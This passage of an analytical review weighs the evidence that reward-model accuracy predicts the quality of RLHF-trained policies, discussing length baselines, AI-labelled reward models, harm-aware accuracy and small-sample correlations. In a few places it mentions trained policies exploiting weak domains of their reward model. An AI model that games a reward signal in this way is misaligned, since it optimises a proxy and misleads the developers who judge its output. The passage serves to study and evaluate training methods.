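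A reward model's score in its worst category predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak. That seems plausible, but they tried 12 measures in 12 domains on nine policies, and among so many combinations a few high correlations would turn up by chance.

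One of their baselines prefers the longer answer. Its accuracy on the human votes is 59.8%, higher than that of three of the nine reward models. On the pairs where people chose the shorter answer, the baseline gets 6%, the OffsetBias model 54% and Nemotron 63%. A model with an accuracy near 60% on all the votes can therefore be one that uses only length or one that has learned much more. Accuracy on the pairs where people chose the shorter answer doesn't identify the useful models either, since Nemotron did best on those pairs and produced the lowest-scoring policy.

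DPO trained these policies on a fixed set of answers, so none of them could drift towards new answers that its reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to this base model and training method.

### Less accurate reward models trained on AI labels

Lee and colleagues also had people judge the policies. The less accurate reward models that they trained on AI labels gave policies that were about as good or better:

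| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

For the first two tasks, the policy columns show how often people preferred the trained policy to the initial one. For harmlessness, they show the share of answers that people rated harmless, which was 64% before training. In direct comparisons, the policy trained with AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness.

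For summaries, this is about what the noise formula predicts. With independent normal errors, a reward model with 74.2% accuracy gives 87% of the gain of one with 79.3%. If the log-odds of winning rise in proportion to the gain, a win rate of 73% should fall to 70%, and human raters' judgments gave 71%. Lee and colleagues' study was too small to detect such a difference. They divided about 2,000 contexts among all their comparisons, and even 700 in one comparison would leave a margin of error of 3.4 points. The result therefore shows only that 5 points of accuracy make little difference in this range, not that accuracy is irrelevant.

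A third reward model for summaries, trained on labels from a much smaller AI, had 66.4% accuracy, and people preferred its policy to the initial one 68% of the time. Across these three models, a 13-point difference in accuracy corresponds to a 5-point difference in win rate. But a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. A fourth model, trained on labels that an AI gave in response to a simpler prompt, reached 77.9%, yet its policy was worse than the one from the 74.2% model.

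The accuracies also favour the models trained on human labels, because learning the annotators' habits raises accuracy but may not make the policy better in the eyes of the people who judged it. Checkpoint selection may also have hidden some differences. For each policy, Lee and colleagues chose the best of four high-reward checkpoints using a separate AI judge and their own reading, which would have removed policies that had begun to exploit their reward model.

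They conclude that a reward model's accuracy correlates with its usefulness but may not measure it well, and that the real test is to train a policy with the reward model and have people evaluate that policy.

### Counting only the harmful mistakes

If ordinary accuracy is a weak guide, a better count of mistakes might do more. The harm-aware accuracy of Shang and colleagues counts an example with a preferred answer $y^+$ and one or more rejected answers $y_k^-$ as correct if

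$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of answers sampled from the initial policy. Ordinary accuracy is the same formula without $\bar V(x)$, so harm-aware accuracy can never be lower. A developer can reuse the sampled answers for every reward model under comparison, which keeps the extra cost small next to a training run.

The measure does not account for cases where the preferred answer also scores below the policy's average. Training will then usually make that answer less likely too, which is harmful if it is the best one available.

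A second version gives each example more weight if the policy is likely to write its answers. Because whole answers have extremely small probabilities, Shang and colleagues take each answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean) and multiply the two averages together. If two 100-token answers average 50% per token instead of 25%, the pair counts 4 times as much, although it is $2^{200}$ times as likely. The weighting didn't consistently help, so Shang and colleagues infer that unlikely answers are not a main reason for accuracy's weak correlation. The test gives little support for this, because the weights vary so much less than the probabilities do.

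The experiment used 13 public reward models with a wide range of scores on *RewardBench 2*, and four policies, which were two Llama models, OLMo-2-1B-SFT and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each training run was repeated three times. The correlations with true gain were all below 0.4, even for the harm-aware measure, and showed similar trends on another set of prompts and with another reward model used as the ground truth. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set.

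They also report regret, the percentage of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the most accurate reward model. Using harm-aware accuracy usually lowered regret. We can apply the same formula to the other comparisons. In the PPO experiment, choosing by benchmark score loses 14% of the best gain among the nine matched models, but 94% among all 17, because the highest-scoring model started from Llama. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, choosing by accuracy on human votes would have lost nothing, because the most accurate reward model produced the best policy.

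Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings carry only coarse information about the true reward, and that benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training. Counting mistakes differently would not fix either problem.

### Filtering out poor models and choosing among good ones

*RewardBench 2* interprets its results as support for using accuracy as a filter, with a decent score necessary but not sufficient for good results from RLHF. The evidence that a decent score is necessary is thin under PPO, because it rests on three reward models with deliberately flipped labels, and no developer would release a model like the two worst. The cut-off is also uncertain, because performance rises somewhere between 68% and 76% pairwise accuracy on the first RewardBench and no matched model falls in that range. The evidence that a decent score is not sufficient is stronger, since four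 of the nine well-regarded reward models on Chatbot Arena failed to improve their policy.

Correlations shrink when the models compared have similar scores, so a weak correlation among good models is limited evidence against using accuracy to rank them. Across the 12 matched models in the PPO experiment, including the three with flipped labels, the correlation is 0.88. The standard deviation of their benchmark scores is 19 points, compared with 6 for the nine good models. If the relationship were a straight line with even scatter, the narrower range alone would lower the correlation to about 0.5. The observed correlation among the nine is −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.49, so the relationship probably flattens among good models, though this is not certain.

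Restricted range explains less of the weak correlations in Shang and colleagues' comparison, because they deliberately chose a wide range of reward models. The small sample is a bigger problem. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, which includes both zero and the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found under PPO.

The measure of policy quality may matter as much as either. Accuracy predicted policy quality best on Chatbot Arena, where the accuracy labels, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from the same website. It predicted worst when accuracy was measured on a general benchmark and policy quality was an average over standard tests. A developer should therefore measure accuracy on prompts and judges like those the policy will face, and check a shortlist of reward models with short training runs, because good reward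 models differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

A firmer answer would take far more training. Researchers would need about 85 reward models, and a policy trained with each, to detect a true correlation of 0.3 in four out of five attempts.
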